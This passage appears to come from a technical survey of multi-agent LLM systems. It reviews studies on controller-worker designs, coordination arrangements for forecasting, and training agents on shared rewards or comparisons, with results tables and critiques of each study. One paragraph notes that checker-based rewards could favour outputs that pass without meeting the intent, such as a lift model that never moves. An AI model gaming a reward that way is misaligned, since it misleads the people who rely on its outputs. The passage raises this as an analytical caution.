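| Gemma 4 31B, programs | 81.3% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 95.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, programs | 86.7% | 73.3% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
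| DeepSeek V4 Flash, programs | 98.7% | 95.3% | 98.7% | 99.3% |

On average, ODSA scored 9.0 points above a single answer, and the script scored 7.4 points above it. Most of the gain therefore came from drawing several answers and combining them. The remaining 1.6 points amount to less than one problem in 50, so the evidence that the controller itself helped is weak.

The controller did seem to help choose among answers. When a run contained at least one correct exam answer, ODSA returned a correct one 81% to 82% of the time, compared with 73% to 75% for the script. But dividing each method's accuracy by these rates gives the share of runs that contained a correct answer, and ODSA's share was lower. With GPT-OSS, it was about 62%, compared with 72% for the script.

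The approaches the controller named may be partly responsible. When Meng and Zhang removed them and gave each worker only the problem, GPT-OSS's exam score rose by 7.3 points, so a controller's suggestions can evidently lead workers away from the answer. DeepSeek's score fell by 3.3 points and Gemma's stayed the same.

No agent could run code, even on the programming problems, so the verifier judged programs only by reading them. ODSA's results are therefore weak evidence about a controller that works with a formal checker.

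### Strong planners and weak workers

If a builder uses a controller, it may be worth putting more resources into it than into the workers. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave one controller three specialists: a web searcher, a coder that could run Python, and a file reader. The specialists could not communicate with one another. All four agents wrote to a shared memory, but only the controller read it.

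The controller and the specialists were Qwen3 models with between 1.7 and 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's size. Żywot and colleagues could also switch on "thinking", in which a model reasons at length before it acts, for either kind of agent. These are the scores of an 8-billion-parameter controller on GAIA, a set of questions that require tools:

| Size of the specialists | Controller without thinking | Controller with thinking |
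|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 7.9% | 23.0% |
| 8 billion | 12.7% | 23.0% |
| 32 billion | 13.3% | 23.6% |

With thinking enabled in the controller, making the specialists almost 20 times larger added 0.6 points. Enabling it in the specialists alone raised the score only from 12.7% to 15.8%, and it added 6.1 seconds per question because they reasoned before each tool call. Enabling it in the controller added 0.6 seconds, because better plans cut the average number of tool calls from 2.7 to 1.1. Żywot and colleagues conclude that such systems are "planner-limited rather than executor-limited".

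That conclusion fits these specialists, which mostly ran a search or a short program. A worker that has to prove a hard lemma needs ability that a good plan can't supply. The evidence also shows more benefit from thinking than from size, since replacing the 8-billion-parameter controller with a 32-billion-parameter one brought only moderate gains.

The group of 8-billion-parameter agents matched a single 32-billion-parameter agent with the same tools on GAIA and beat it on competition mathematics, 55% to 45%. A single 8-billion-parameter agent with the same tools and thinking enabled is a fairer comparison, and it scored 21.8% on GAIA, close to the group's 23.0%, but only 40% on the mathematics. The single agent reread its whole history at every step, whereas the group's controller worked from a compact summary. Some of the difference may therefore come from the shorter context, which a single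 agent could also use.

When a group depends on its controller's plan, a mistake in that plan can make the whole group fail, which is the weakness Reid and colleagues warn about. If a controller divides the lift's requirements correctly 80% of the time, the group can succeed at most 80% of the time, even with perfect workers. Agents that each made their own plan could avoid this limit if a reliable checker picked out the right result, but they would repeat one another's work.

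Workers may also have to wait for a controller's next instruction, one of the delays that DeLM's design aims to remove.

### Five arrangements with the same information

In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov compared a controller with four other arrangements of Claude Opus 4.6 on 100 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. Every arrangement had the same tools, question data and limit on the length of each reply, but total computation could vary.

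They scored forecasts with the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The average score splits into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

Uncertainty depends only on the questions. Calibration error is low if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Resolution is high if the forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't. Before the experiment, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov predicted how each arrangement would do on the last two parts:

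| Arrangement | Prediction | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agents, averaged | Moderate error, high resolution | 0.020 | 0.110 | 0.159 | $0.10 |
| Debate | Both fall from round to round | 0.020 | 0.100 | 0.170 | $0.23 |
| Controller with specialists | Low error, moderate resolution | 0.025 | 0.112 | 0.162 | $0.31 |
| Relay of three stages | Both depend on the first stage | 0.013 | 0.109 | 0.153 | $0.36 |
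| Discussion until agreement | Very low error around the agreed value, very low resolution | 0.026 | 0.094 | 0.181 | $0.10 |

The paper counts three of the five predictions as upheld, but only the one about independent agents clearly fits the results. Discussion until agreement had the lowest resolution, as predicted, but also the highest calibration error. Debate had low resolution, but the paper reports only final values, which can't show whether resolution fell between rounds. Almost any result would fit the prediction about the relay.

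Nechepurenko and Shuvalov expected the controller's final review to improve calibration, but the controller's error was the second highest. They suggest that uncertainty about how much weight to give its specialists made the controller's probabilities worse. On the questions that every arrangement completed, the controller's Brier score was within 0.0002 of the score from averaging three independent forecasts, but the controller cost three times as much.

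None of the differences between arrangements was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The agents could also see the market price, which scored 0.152, and they couldn't search the web for anything the market had missed, so coordination had little to add. One question shows how discussion can make a forecast worse. When asked whether oil would reach a certain price, which it did, the independent agents averaged 58% and the controller gave 55%, but the debaters lowered their forecast to 12% during discussion.

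### Training agents on a shared reward

Training agents to coordinate before they start a task can replace some of a controller's work. In *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained agents that each act on their own context but receive one reward for their combined output. Agent *i*, with history *h<sub>i</sub>*, writes response *a<sub>i</sub>* with probability π<sub>*i*</sub>(*a<sub>i</sub>* | *h<sub>i</sub>*). This probability does not depend on the other agents' histories, so each trained agent can run on its own.

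A shared reward often arrives only after several turns, which makes it hard to tell which responses helped. Liu and colleagues therefore add a critic, a model that estimates how much reward the group can still expect. If *V*(*h<sub>t</sub>*) is its estimate from all the agents' histories at turn *t*, and *r<sub>t</sub>* is the reward for that turn, the training signal is

δ<sub>*t*</sub> = *r<sub>t</sub>* + γ*V*(*h<sub>t+1</sub>*) − *V*(*h<sub>t</sub>*),

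where γ sets how much later rewards count. A positive δ means that the turn went better than expected, and training then makes every agent's response in that turn more likely.

Suppose one agent writes a lift's motor rules and another writes its door rules, and they share a reward of 1 if the combined specification passes every test. The critic's estimate of the final reward rises from 0.4 before a turn to 0.7 after it. With no reward yet and γ = 1, δ is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. Both agents get this signal even if only the door agent improved the specification, so training needs many examples to separate their contributions.

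The critic sees every agent's history and is used only during training. "Critic" can also mean an agent that stays in the team after training, like the one Estornell, Yao and colleagues (2024) trained together with a question-answering agent in *ACC-Collab*.

Liu and colleagues compared their central critic with two alternatives. In one, each agent has its own critic, which uses only that agent's history. The critic's estimates keep going out of date because the agent's partner is learning too. The other, MAGRPO, has no critic. It samples several joint responses at every turn and continues each one to the end. With *n* agents, *K* samples per turn and *H* turns, it needs *nK*(*K<sup>H</sup>* − 1)/(*K* − 1) model calls. For two agents and four samples, that is 40 calls over two turns and 680 over four, compared with four and eight for a single run with a critic.

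All the agents were small Qwen models, with between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The single model was about as large as the pair combined and had its own training. These are the scores with the central critic:

| Task | Trained single model | Best untrained pair | Trained pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of online posts | 94.7% | 22.7% | 95.2% |
| Introductions to papers | 95.3% | 57.0% | 95.0% |
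| Short programs | 62.5% | 62.5% | 75.2% |
| Letters built from blocks in Minecraft | 49.8% | 18.7% | 68.5% |
| A house built under attack in Minecraft | 55.9% | 46.1% | 52.7% |

Training clearly improved the pairs, but the comparison with a single model is less fair. The single model had one turn on every task, while the pairs had two turns on the programs, with feedback from a syntax check or tests in between, and four in Minecraft. A second turn might have helped the single model as much as a partner did. In writing, where each side had one turn, the scores were level, and the pair finished summaries in 1.8 seconds, compared with 4.0 for the single model. The writing scores measure the relative length of the two parts, their shared vocabulary and the number of linking words, so they don't show whether a summary is accurate.

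The central critic helped most on longer tasks. On the programs, MAGRPO scored 74.3%, nearly the same as with the central critic, but took about 5,000 training steps to settle instead of 2,000. On the block letters, it scored only 50.6%.

A pair of agents can still do worse than one agent when steps must happen in order. In *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration*, Chen, Liu and Amato (2026) gave one agent permission to read a file system and the other permission to change it. The first agent had to report each file's location before the second could act. A pair trained as in the earlier study succeeded 58.9% of the time, while a trained single agent with both permissions succeeded 66.9% of the time.

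Chen and colleagues then gave each agent a small network that tracks the state of the task and predicts the partner's next action. The network uses only what its own agent can see, but it is trained on labels that include information hidden from the agent during the run. The network raised the pair's success rate on the file system task to 73.0%, and pairs with it beat ordinary trained pairs on all six tasks. The tests were small, with 13 problems for the file system task and three for a bridge-building task.

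### Learning from comparisons instead of scores

Good rewards are hard to write, especially for qualities such as faithfulness that no program can measure. In September 2026, Liu and colleagues replaced the reward with comparisons. Two groups attempt the same task, and an annotator picks the better result. The standard model of such choices assumes that each result has a hidden score *R* and that *y* beats *y*′ with probability

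1/(1 + *e*<sup>−(*R*(*y*) − *R*(*y*′))</sup>).

A result that scores one point higher therefore wins 73% of the time. One version of the method uses the comparisons to estimate *R*, then trains the agents on the estimate. The other skips the estimate and directly trains the agents to produce the preferred result more often. Both keep collecting new comparisons as the agents improve.

The table shows the better of the two versions for pairs whose members could not communicate:

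| Task | Best trained single model | Best untrained pair | Pair trained on comparisons | Pair trained on the true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 94.5% | 22.9% | 92.9% | 95.2% |
| Short programs | 65.0% | 62.5% | 61.0% | 75.2% |
| Calls to software functions | 56.3% | 25.5% | 22.7% | 53.4% |
| Travel plans that obey common sense | 75.6% | 66.9% | 70.5% | 84.3% |

Comparisons worked well for summaries but poorly for function calls, where the trained pair did worse than an untrained pair whose agents took turns. The program scores come from only 16 test problems, so a six-point gap amounts to one problem. A scoring function picked the winner of each comparison in place of human annotators, who would be less consistent.

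Showing the pair better examples did not reliably help. When the competing solutions came from one larger model with all the information, the version that estimates *R* fell from 61.0% to 20.3% on the programs. Liu and colleagues explain that the agents could not reproduce solutions that depended on information or abilities they lacked. On the same task, when training used only comparisons collected in advance, one agent learned to do everything while its partner stayed idle.

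These methods would suit formal outputs in one respect, because a proof kernel or model checker could provide rewards automatically. But training would also reward any draft that passes the checker without doing what was intended, such as a model of a lift that never moves. The reward for programs already had a similar bias. It gave 1.5 of its four points when the main function called the partner's helper function, which encourages visible teamwork whether or not the task needs it. None of the three studies trained agents to write proofs or specifications.

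### New partners and new tasks

In their main results, all three studies test agents on new problems of the kind they trained on, with the same partner they had in training. These results don't show that an agent learns a general skill of working with others.

Agents trained to coordinate with one partner may not coordinate with another. In the function-calling task, both agents get the same instructions and can't communicate, so they have to learn a convention for who makes which call. One pair might learn that agent A takes the first half of the request, and another that agent A takes the second half. Either convention works within its pair, but if agent A from the first pair were combined with agent B from the second, both would make the calls for the first half and leave the rest undone.

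Fixed roles reduce this risk. In the travel task, the instructions assign transport and accommodation to one agent and meals and sights to the other, so a new partner would at least have a defined share of the work. Public rules, such as claims in a shared repository, reduce the risk more because any agent that can read them can join. A builder who wants trained agents to work with unfamiliar partners should test them in pairs from separate training runs, and then on a kind of task that is new to both.
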